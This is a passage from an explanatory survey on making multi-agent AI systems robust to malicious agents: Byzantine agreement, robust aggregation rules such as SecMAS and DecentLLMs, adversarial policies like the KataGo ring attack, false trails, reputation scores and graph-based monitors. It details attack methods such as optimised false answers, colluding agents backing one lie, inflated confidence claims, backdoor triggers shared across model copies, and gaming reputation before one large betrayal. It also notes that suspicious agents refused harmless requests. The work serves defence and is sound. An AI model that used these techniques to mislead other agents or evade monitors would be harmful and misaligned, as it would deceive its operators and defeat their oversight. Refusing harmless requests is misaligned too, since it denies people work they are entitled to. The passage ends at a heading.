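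The team of four is large enough to tolerate one traitor even without signatures. But this wouldn't protect the courier rates, because only the web reader visits the couriers' sites. The other three agents could agree on what the web reader told them, and it could still be false. The company would need several web readers so it could compare their reports.

### Agreement, validity and liveness

Agreement means the honest agents settle on the same value. Validity means this value is legitimate by a standard the designer has to choose, such as "an honest agent proposed it". Liveness means the group reaches a decision at all.

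A hostile agent can attack agreement, validity or liveness. Suppose several agents are choosing a courier. If the hostile agent gets half of them to book one courier and half to book another, agreement fails. If it steers them all to a courier that no honest agent proposed, validity fails. If it keeps raising objections until the deadline passes, liveness fails and the parcels don't go out.

A group can easily secure some of these properties by giving up another. If it always picks the first courier in the alphabet, it will agree and never stall, but its choice will ignore the rates. A group that never decides will never make a wrong decision, so it would look perfectly safe in a study that counts only wrong decisions.

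A group can promptly agree on a rate that an honest agent proposed and still be wrong if every honest agent has read the same false page.

### Means and medians

An aggregation rule can limit how far malicious reports move the result. Suppose five agents report the rate for a large parcel as 10, 10, 11, 90 and 95 euros, and the last two are malicious. The mean is 43.20 euros, far from every report. The median, the middle report in order of size, is 11 euros.

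If a group averages its agents' reports, a single malicious report can move the mean as far as the attacker likes. The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as most of the agents are honest, but it can still move a long way within that range. Suppose five agents report 10, 10, 11, 90 and 95, so the median is 11. If an attacker takes over the agent that reported 11 and has it report 92, the median rises to 90.

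The median also protects less when honest agents disagree. If the three honest reports were 8, 11 and 14 euros, two very high malicious reports would make the median 14, and two very low ones would make it 8. The attacker can't push the median outside the range of honest reports, but moving it within that range may be enough to change which courier looks cheapest.

Most answers from language models are text, which has no middle value. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, get around this by turning answers into scores. In this system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer a question without seeing each other's answers. Several evaluator agents then rate each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. If $A_i^k$ is the list of five scores that evaluator $k$ gives to answer $i$, the combined score is the geometric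 median

$$s_i = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{k} \lVert z - A_i^k \rVert,$$

which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. The answer with the best combined score wins. A minority of hostile evaluators who give full marks to a bad answer and zero to the good ones can't move the result far.

DecentLLMs has no leader. Jo and Park criticize earlier systems in which one agent, the leader, proposed an answer and the others voted on it. They argue that a hostile leader could waste a round, and several in a row could waste many. The others might also approve a mediocre proposal when a better answer was available but had not been proposed.

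### Can language models agree on a number?

Protocols for the Byzantine generals problem assume that loyal participants follow them exactly. Language models might not, even with no attacker present. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a simple game. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number to all the others with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

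A run counted as valid consensus only if all the honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it. It didn't matter which number they chose, so none of them had a reason to hold out for a particular one.

The agents reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs without an attacker. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

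In runs with no malicious participants, warning the agents that some might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, and successful groups took about twice as long to agree. Similarly, telling agents in the simulated laboratory to be suspicious made them refuse harmless requests.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent greatly reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an illegitimate number, so the attack damaged liveness far more than validity.

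The instructions probably explain part of this. The malicious agents aimed to prevent agreement and counted a timeout as a win, so stalling was the obvious strategy. An attacker who wanted the group to choose a particular number would have behaved differently. The honest agents' instructions also said in one place that all agents had to propose the same number to win. An honest agent that took this literally would have kept waiting for the malicious one to propose the same number.

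The $n > 3f$ limit can't explain the failures. It comes from a traitor's ability to tell different generals different things, and in this game every agent had to send the same message to everyone. A conventional program could have solved the attacker-free game in one round, by having every agent announce its number and adopt the lowest. The sensible lesson for the company is to let agents propose and have ordinary software count. (Both models were small, and a stronger one might well find the lowest-number rule for itself.)

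### Six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that groups of seven language-model agents often gave the right answer even when six were malicious, and describes this as exceeding the classical limit of two malicious agents.

In the first experiments, the "malicious" agents were GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted simply to answer the question, not to mislead anyone. The honest agent was the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per subject that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong.

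On the school mathematics questions, the groups gave the right answer 70% to 90% of the time, depending on which agents could talk to each other. But 63% to 71% of the individual answers were already right before any discussion. Even if the honest agent never made a mistake, the six "malicious" agents must have been right more than half the time, which is more often than a real attacker would be.

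The second subject was harder. It used questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, and the seven agents got only 23% to 34% of their first answers right. The group's success rate ranged from 10%, when a weak agent sat at the centre of a star network, to 90%, when the strong agent did.

Zheng and colleagues then built a rule that weights answers by confidence. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, a trained classifier estimates each agent's confidence from the internal activity of its model. They tested this version with one honest agent running Llama 3.1 8B and six agents running the older Llama 3 8B. Only the honest agent was right at the start, but the group was right on all ten questions in every network.

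One right answer can beat six wrong ones this way if the agents report their confidence honestly. But an attacker who runs its own model could report whatever confidence figure wins.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, published in May 2026, tested this. Four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol answered problems from a 2025 mathematics competition alongside three adversarial agents, which gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. The honest agents all answered every problem correctly before hearing from the other agents, but under the confidence rule, the group's answer was right 10% of the time.

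*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes a different method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore what others claim about themselves. Each agent scores its own answer and the answers it receives. It discards up to $F$ of the received answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the group answered 93.3% of the same problems correctly.

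That is a large improvement, but a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, since four of the seven agents started with the correct answer. Even with a good filter, discussion led the group to get two of the thirty problems wrong. It also took 91 model calls per problem, with seven agents and six rounds of discussion. Discussion is more useful when some honest agents are weak. In tests with small open models on 500 mathematics problems, the weaker honest agents improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger ones improved slightly.

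The method also needs a dense network, because an agent that discards three answers must have more than three neighbours. More precisely, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside that group. Discarding answers then can't split the network into isolated parts.

### Why the results differ

The three studies gave the agents different tasks and counted different things as success.

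| Study | What an agent could check for itself | What the attackers did | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Nothing, since every starting number was equally good | Tried to prevent agreement | All honest agents held the same legitimate number and enough agents voted to stop |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether an answer was correct | Answered normally with a weaker model | The group's answer was correct |
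| *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* | Whether an answer was correct | Gave a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence | Most of the seven agents ended with the correct answer |

An agent can work through a mathematics problem and find that six colleagues are wrong, but it can't check an arbitrary number this way, because nothing makes 17 a better choice than 32. The lieutenants likewise can't work out for themselves what the commander ordered. The $n > 3f$ limit applies when participants have no information except what they tell each other, so a good result on checkable questions doesn't exceed it.

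The success criteria matter almost as much. Zheng and colleagues used a rule that automatically picks one answer, so they couldn't have observed stalling, the main failure in the number game. They could also score a group as fully correct while several of its members still held the wrong answer.

Most of the company's questions fall in between. Any agent can check the coder's totals by repeating the sum, but an agent can't work out a courier's rate, so the pessimistic results are the better guide for rates.

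### SecMAS

SecMAS, the aggregation rule that Wang and colleagues propose, compares the answers with each other instead of relying on an agent or evaluator to judge how good each one is. Software first converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows.

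If $m$ agents answer and at most $f$ of them are malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its $m - f - 2$ most similar neighbours:

$$S(r^k) = \sum_{l \in N^k} \cos(\mathbf{e}^k, \mathbf{e}^l),$$

where $\mathbf{e}^k$ is the embedding of answer $r^k$ and $N^k$ is its set of neighbours. The answer with the highest score wins.

In this invented example, five agents each give an answer, and at most one agent is malicious, so each answer has two neighbours. Agents A to D are honest, and E is malicious.

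| Answer | Two most similar answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | B (0.95), C (0.93) | 1.88 |
| B | A (0.95), C (0.94) | 1.89 |
| C | B (0.94), A (0.93) | 1.87 |
| D | C (0.92), B (0.91) | 1.83 |
| E | D (0.65), B (0.62) | 1.27 |

SecMAS chooses B. The malicious answer loses because its score depends on its similarity to the honest answers. E could raise its score by writing an answer closer to the honest ones, but then winning would do less harm.

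Malicious agents can raise each other's scores by submitting identical text. Suppose there are four honest agents and two malicious ones, and the limit is set at two, so each answer again has two neighbours. Each malicious answer gets 1.00 from the other and perhaps 0.65 from the nearest honest answer, for a total of 1.65. The malicious answers still lose if the honest answers are as similar as in the table. But if the honest answers had a similarity of only 0.80 to each other, each would score 1.60 and the malicious agents would win.

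That is why the guarantee has two main assumptions, that most agents are honest and that honest answers cluster around the correct one. Suppose every honest answer has a similarity of more than $1 - \epsilon$ to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's similarity to the correct one is then more than

$$1 - C^2 \epsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

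For five agents and one attacker, $C = 3$. If honest answers have a similarity of more than 0.98 to the correct answer, the winning answer has a similarity of more than $1 - 9 \times 0.02 = 0.82$ to it, regardless of which agent wrote it.

The guarantee weakens quickly as honest answers spread out. With ten agents and two attackers, as in the main experiments, $C^2$ is about 10.2, so the theorem guarantees a similarity above zero only if every honest answer has a similarity above 0.90. In runs without attackers, the finished solutions had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the correct ones. The theorem applies to subtask answers, which may have been closer, but the good experimental results probably come more from how the rule behaves in practice than from what the proof guarantees.

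### Optimised false answers

To attack the decision rules, Wang and colleagues had a model write several false answers and tried them on a copy of the decision process. Another model explained why each answer had worked or failed, and the first model then revised the best ones, for up to 15 rounds.

The table covers attacks by two malicious agents in a group of ten. It gives the lowest and highest shares of tasks with a wrong final answer across five fields, including law and finance. The well-informed attacker knew the honest agents' answers, the rule and the manager's model.

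| Rule | Attacker who knew none of the three | Attacker who knew all three |
|---|---|---|
| DecentLLMs | 47% to 54% | 90% to 94% |
| SecMAS | 2% or less | 2% or less |

DecentLLMs is designed to resist hostile evaluators, but these attacks didn't need any. The malicious workers wrote answers that honest evaluators rated highly, and combining scores robustly can't correct a mistake that most evaluators make.

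The confidence rule from the 6-in-7 study also did badly. Wang and colleagues optimised false answers against the version that uses a trained classifier. In one test, they used those answers against the version in which agents state their own confidence, and 94% of tasks ended with wrong results. This fits the finding from the mathematics competition.

SecMAS depends on the assumed maximum number of attackers. It became vulnerable when this limit was set to one but two agents were malicious. Any limit from two to four worked, with almost no loss of quality, so Wang and colleagues recommend setting it just below half the group. That advice assumes the company knows how many separate parties it is dealing with, which a Sybil attack would prevent. The manager that applies the rule must also be honest.

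The tasks favored the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them and their solutions, and the researchers kept only those whose solutions Claude Opus 5 accepted. With SecMAS and no attackers, the system gave no wrong final answers. If honest agents are always right, their answers will naturally cluster, so we can't tell from these experiments what happens on questions that honest agents often get wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might succeed if the quality of honest answers varied a lot.

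Small errors could also get through. Two reports that differ only in whether they give a rate of €4.10 or €5.10 would probably have very similar embeddings, so the false one could easily be chosen. When the attackers in the experiments aimed for a particular false answer, it differed substantially from the truth. A company that cares about a single number would do better to extract that number from each report and take the median.

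### When agreement is weak evidence

All these rules treat agreement between agents as a sign that they are right, which makes sense if their errors are independent. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right about 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent, if they always make the same errors.

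**Shared models.** Five copies of one model are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way, and a text that an attacker has optimised to fool one copy will probably fool the others. A shared model also undermines the limit on the number of malicious agents, because if the model has a backdoor, the trigger could turn all five copies malicious. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of a single model.

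**Shared sources.** Suppose the company sends five web readers, all honest and all running on different models, to the courier's altered page. They all report €4.10, so the median is €4.10 and SecMAS would find five nearly identical answers. No agent is malicious, so the system is well within any limit on malicious agents, but all five reports come from the same page. Similarly, the analysts in *Lying with Truths* had all read the same feed.

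**Secret collusion.** Suppose an attacker secretly controls two of the five agents in the yes-or-no example and has both give the wrong answer. The majority is now right only if all three honest agents are, which happens $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the time. Keeping attackers to fewer than half of the group therefore protects it only if the honest agents are reliably right. Collusion also helps the attacker when there are many possible answers, because two liars acting separately would usually give different wrong answers, while colluders can back the same one.

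Collusion does not affect the Byzantine generals result, because the result already assumes that the traitors coordinate as well as they can. Collusion becomes a problem when a company treats each vote as separate evidence.

### Restoring some independence

Independence among agents is arguably a matter of degree, and some evidence suggests that a company can increase it by using a wider range of models. When Wang and colleagues assigned each agent a model at random from a pool, their attacks succeeded less often as the pool grew from two models to eight.

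The agents' errors may not have become more independent, however. In that experiment, the attacker couldn't see the honest answers and had to estimate them by running similar agents, so a more varied group may simply have been harder to predict. Different models can also make the same mistakes because they share training data.

Diversity conflicts somewhat with SecMAS, because the rule works best when honest answers look alike. Ideally, a company's agents would give similar answers when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. Asking for short answers in a fixed format might help, since it removes differences in style without making the agents reason alike.

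Agents that answer before they see other answers, as the workers in DecentLLMs do, can't copy each other's mistakes. The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents all had the right answer at first, but confident agents they didn't know swayed them during the discussion. The company could record a vote before any discussion and investigate if the result changes a lot afterwards.

None of these experiments varied the sources, so the argument for using separate sources relies only on counting. If three web readers use the courier's page and two use the latest invoice, the median of the five reports still matches the page. It would be better to combine the three reports from the page into one before comparing it with the invoice. If the two sources then disagree, neither has a majority, but a person can see the conflict and call the courier.

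The second source adds less if the same person could have tampered with both. Checking the web page against the invoice would reveal a stranger's changes to the page, but it would be less useful against a dishonest courier, who wrote the invoice too.

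## Misbehaviour caused by another agent's actions alone

An attacker can make an agent fail just by acting where the agent can observe it. For example, a driver who can't access a self-driving car's software can still swerve in front of its camera. By contrast, the attackers described so far have all given the victim something to read, such as a message, a web page or a notebook entry.

Most research on this kind of misbehaviour concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The agent learns a policy, a rule that selects its next action from what it has observed. An adversarial policy is designed to make another agent perform badly.

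### Treating the victim as part of the environment

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes the setting as a game between an adversary $\alpha$ and a victim $\nu$. In each state $s$ both players choose an action, and a function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The adversary can watch the victim act as often as it likes but can't see inside it, change it or alter what it observes. The victim has stopped learning, so its policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed.

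The attacker can therefore treat the victim's actions as part of the rules:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

A two-player game has become a one-player problem in which the victim is part of the environment, much like gravity. The attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots,$$

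where $r_t$ is the attacker's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If one player's gain is the other's loss, this also maximises the victim's loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the problem.

Assuming a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it. Freezing prevents new faults, but it also lets an attacker with a copy of the model practise against the exact agent it will later face.

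### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents, using adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victims.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's real position from the runner and showed it a fixed, typical starting position instead.

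| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Doesn't see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner made the runner worse, but hiding the adversary made the runner almost unbeatable. The adversary must therefore have won through what the runner saw. Extra information can hurt a trained policy, even though an ideal reasoner would ignore whatever didn't help. The strangeness of the adversary's behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

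The attack didn't work everywhere. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of matches, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents. The attack also did much worse when the robots had four legs, perhaps because each observes fewer of its opponent's joint positions (15 numbers instead of 24), which leaves the adversary less to manipulate.

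Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. However, a runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play a normal blocker, and new adversaries beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner. The new adversaries won by a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had blocked attacks that merely confuse the runner, and that more retraining might help.

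### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a better player might have resisted. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

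The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

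| KataGo's search, in visits per move | Games won by the second adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

These figures are for KataGo without the passing rule, and the last two come from only 50 games each. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware.

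The adversary trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The second was to alternate attack and retraining for nine rounds. The third was to build a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

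| Defence | Games won by a new adversary | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Nine rounds taught the program to beat the adversaries it had met, usually in more than 95% of games when it searched enough. But the final adversary beat it with a ring of a slightly different shape, after using 26% as much computing power as the defence. Another adversary used less than 5% as much computing power as the defence and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. People find all these rings about equally easy to handle, but the network had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

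The vision transformer also lost, so KataGo's type of network probably did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself, because an opponent that shares the system's habits rarely tests them.

They also found that defending against an attack that stays the same takes little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. A faster way to find attacks might therefore allow a program to train against enough of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a study of how to make agents reliable in unfamiliar settings, describes one candidate, MADRID. It searches directly for situations in which a policy fails, without training an opponent. The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for current networks.

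### Ordinary opponents and trained exploiters

Let $u(\pi, o)$ be the average result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $o$, and let $D$ be the range of opponents in training and testing. A good record shows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}[u(\pi, o)]$$

is high. Resistance to attack depends on

$$\min_{o} u(\pi, o),$$

the result against the worst possible opponent. If almost nobody in $D$ builds rings, a player that mishandles them loses almost nothing on average. An adversary searches for exactly such gaps, and once it finds one, it can create the rare situation in every game.

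Exploitability measures how much a best reply could gain. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \left[ \max_{\pi'_i} u_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right],$$

where $\pi$ now stands for the policies of all the players in $\mathcal{N}$, $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. This is the average amount that a player could gain by changing policy while the others kept theirs. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing alone.

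Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. Against opponents who always choose scissors, this player gains an average of a quarter of a point per game, while one who picks all three equally often gains nothing, so a tournament full of scissors players would rank the rock-heavy player higher. But the rock-heavy player loses a quarter of a point per game to an opponent who always chooses paper. If two rock-heavy players play each other, either could gain that much by switching to paper, so $e(\pi) = 1/4$.

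Self-play doesn't always leave an agent easy to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of Solly, an agent for a small three-player form of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters gained about one point per round against an early version and less and less against later ones. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against a varied group of opponents were also harder to exploit than agents trained alone. However, an exploiter eventually beat the agents from every method more than half the time.

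A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of vulnerability, because the attacker may have searched badly. During the nine rounds of Go training, three adversaries did poorly against the victims they were meant to beat, which made those victims look robust, but the final adversary beat all of them.

### Hostile teammates

A hostile member of a cooperative team can do harm just by not doing its job. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier attack on such teams for not separating this harm from the effects of deception. The honest members might have failed because the hostile one misled them or because it didn't do its share of the work. In the paper's own experiments, one member acting at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply. The test for induced misbehaviour replaces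 the hostile member with an honest one, which removes both causes at once. Comparing the hostile member with one that does nothing would help to separate them.

Developers also learn little about their agents from sabotage. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary collected no coins, and every victim scored zero. The paper's method trains adversaries that can't win by sabotage alone. In a cooking game, one of these adversaries found that its partner relied on the two cooks walking around each other clockwise. A cook with a different habit could leave both stuck, each waiting for the other to move. A well-meaning new partner might cause the same failure, so the weakness is worth fixing even if nobody attacks.

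### Learning whom to trust

A team could prepare for betrayal by training with a member that sometimes turns hostile, but if every agent always expects betrayal, they will stop cooperating. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) aim to make agents suspicious only when they have evidence.

In a Bayesian game, players lack some information about each other and act on probabilities. Here the missing information is each agent's type, $\theta^i$, which is 0 for a cooperative agent and 1 for a hostile one. Each agent's type is drawn at random at the start of each round, and an adversarial policy then chooses the hostile agent's actions. The other agents aren't told which one is hostile, so each uses its history $H$ of observations and actions to update its belief $p(\theta \mid H)$ about everyone's type.

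Suppose an agent gives a teammate a 10% chance of being hostile. The teammate then walks away from a fight, which a cooperative agent would do 20% of the time and a hostile one 80%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hostility becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31.$$

A second independent occurrence raises the probability to 0.64, and a third raises it to 0.88. The agent can keep cooperating after one odd move and stop relying on the teammate after three.

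The team looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)} \left[ \min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s) \right],$$

where $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected future reward from state $s$ and $\hat{\pi}$ is the hostile agent's policy. The inner minimum assumes that a hostile agent does its worst, and the average weights each possibility by the agent's current belief. Earlier methods used the initial probabilities $p(\theta)$ throughout, so agents never took account of what they had seen. Li and colleagues prove that, given unlimited time, updating does at least as well. In practice an agent doesn't know the policies that Bayes' rule requires, so a neural network estimates the belief. It learns from training games in which the researchers know who was hostile.

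The method was tested in two simple games and in StarCraft II, where a team of four soldiers fought three enemies. With earlier methods, a hostile soldier could walk away and draw two honest ones after it, leaving the last to face all three enemies. It could also move forward as if to help, so that two injured teammates stepped back and exposed a third. Teams that updated their beliefs kept concentrating their fire and protecting injured members. Averaged over several kinds of disturbance, they earned about 25% more reward than teams using the earlier methods in StarCraft and about 6% more in the simpler games. Under the most demanding attack, they did about as well as agents that had been told who was hostile, and they lost little performance when everyone cooperated.

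That test was fair because the attackers trained against the finished, frozen policy. But it included only one hostile agent at a time, and that agent stayed hostile throughout. Li and colleagues consider several attackers a straightforward extension but did not test it. The proof also provides little assurance for short games, where a hostile agent could cooperate until one betrayal is enough to decide the result.

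### False traces

Agents can also coordinate by responding to marks that others leave in the environment, without watching each other, which biologists call stigmergy. An ant that has found food leaves a scent trail, other ants follow it and add to it, and the scent evaporates if they stop. The company's notebook works similarly when the coder acts on an entry without hearing from the agent that wrote it.

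A false trace works because a follower sees the mark and not the reason for it. Suppose robots follow trails whose strength $\tau$ changes at each step according to

$$\tau_{t+1} = (1 - \rho)\tau_t + d,$$

where $\rho$ is the share that evaporates and $d$ is the amount that robots add. The trail settles at $d/\rho$. If $\rho = 0.1$ and five honest robots add 0.2 each, the trail to the real target settles at 10. One hostile robot that adds 1.0 per step can keep up an equally strong trail to a dead end. If robots choose trails in proportion to their strength, half of them will go the wrong way.

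Honest robots strengthen the false trail themselves if they mark every path they take, but not if they mark a path only after finding the target. Faster evaporation clears a false trail sooner once the hostile robot has left, but it also weakens true trails. Limiting how much each robot can add addresses the problem more directly, because the hostile robot in the example has five times the influence of an honest one.

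### A token economy for robots

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) built such a limit into a blockchain, a shared record that every robot copies and that the robots extend by majority agreement. Its contents are very hard to alter afterwards. The robots left no physical marks, so the experiments cover false reports but not false trails.

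The robots moved at random over black and white tiles and had to estimate the share of white ones, which was 25%. Sending an estimate cost tokens. A program stored in the ledger gave every robot some tokens at the start and further payments at longer and longer intervals. It also rejected estimates that were too far from the rest and rewarded the robots whose estimates it accepted. A Byzantine robot that kept sending false estimates earned no rewards, ran out of tokens and could then send very little.

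In the main experiment, up to nine of 24 robots always reported 0% white tiles. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when all the robots were honest. Averaging all the reports would do much worse. For example, nine reports of 0% and fifteen of 25% average about 15.6%, an error of more than nine points. Nine of 24 is over the one-third limit for the Byzantine generals, but these robots sign their messages and can each inspect the floor. The robots took longer to agree when more of them were Byzantine.

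In simulation, the results were similar when the Byzantine robots sent random values, and the median error stayed below 3 points in swarms of up to 120 robots when a quarter of them were Byzantine. The researchers ran each condition only five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation.

These experiments don't show how much the tokens contributed, because the comparison method had neither tokens nor a filter for unusual estimates. With nine zeros and fifteen reports close to 25%, a plain median would also give a good answer. Tokens should matter more over a long mission, when a robot could otherwise keep sending false reports without penalty. Tokens can also penalise honest robots. In one run, two honest robots sent poor early estimates after only a few readings and earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots from then on.

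Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter Byzantine robots could get around their rules, for example by sending wrong estimates that are close enough to the others to earn a reward. The floor never changed, and the number of robots was fixed and known. In a swarm that anyone could join, a Sybil attacker could collect starting tokens for every false identity. The program also suited only this kind of task, which one honest robot could have done alone. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general version that developers can adapt to other kinds of observation.

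## Detecting malicious agents and repairing the damage

The tokens in Strobel and colleagues' robot swarm worked as a simple reputation, because a robot that earned tokens for its earlier reports could spend them to send more. A company could likewise keep a score for each agent and stop using those with low scores.

### Reputation scores

The beta score uses only an agent's number of good outcomes $r$ and bad outcomes $s$:

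$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

This is the estimated chance that the next outcome will be good, assuming every level of reliability was equally likely before the agent had a record. An agent with no record scores 0.50.

Suppose the company invites outside agents to report courier rates. One of them reports eight correct rates and scores $9/10 = 0.90$. It then lies twice, and its score falls only to $9/12 = 0.75$. If the company uses any agent that scores at least 0.70, it will keep using this one until the third lie.

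An agent with a longer record of good outcomes can lie more often and still keep a high score. With 98 good outcomes, it could lie 41 times and still score above 0.70. The score also counts every outcome equally, so an attacker can build a good record on small parcels and then use it to cheat on one large contract.

The company could make old outcomes count for less, for instance by multiplying both totals by 0.8 before adding each new outcome. The agent in the example would then score 0.84 after its eight correct reports and 0.57 after the two lies. But its score would also recover faster, reaching 0.81 after eight more correct reports. Weighting outcomes by the money at stake deals more directly with the attacker who waits for a large contract before betraying the company.

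An attacker can also escape a bad score by coming back under a new name. An agent with eight good outcomes and ten bad ones scores 0.45, while a newcomer scores 0.50. The company could start newcomers lower, but that would also penalise honest ones. As with Sybil attacks, the real remedy is to make new identities hard to obtain.

Someone also has to judge which outcomes were good. If nobody notices that a reported rate of €4.10 should have been €5.10, the false report raises the agent's score. In Ahn and Chang's attack on shared memory, the malicious agent answered normally in the tasks where it planted its notes, so a score based on its answers would probably have risen while it prepared the attack.

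### Agents as nodes and messages as edges

A monitor that reads the agents' messages doesn't have to wait for a record of outcomes. Many such monitors represent the system as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages or message channels as edges. They convert the text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that SecMAS also uses to compare answers. A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers by combining them with its neighbours'. A second update adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the numbers into a label for each agent or edge.

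The graph adds context that a single message lacks. An instruction to run a program is ordinary in a team with a coder, but it looks more suspicious if it comes right after an unusual report from the web reader.

G-Safeguard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is trained on recorded conversations in which people have labelled the attackers. It cuts the outgoing links of any agent it classifies as harmful. Other monitors, such as BlindGuard and XG-Guard, learn what normal conversations look like and flag departures from them, so they don't need examples of attacks.

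### INFA-Guard

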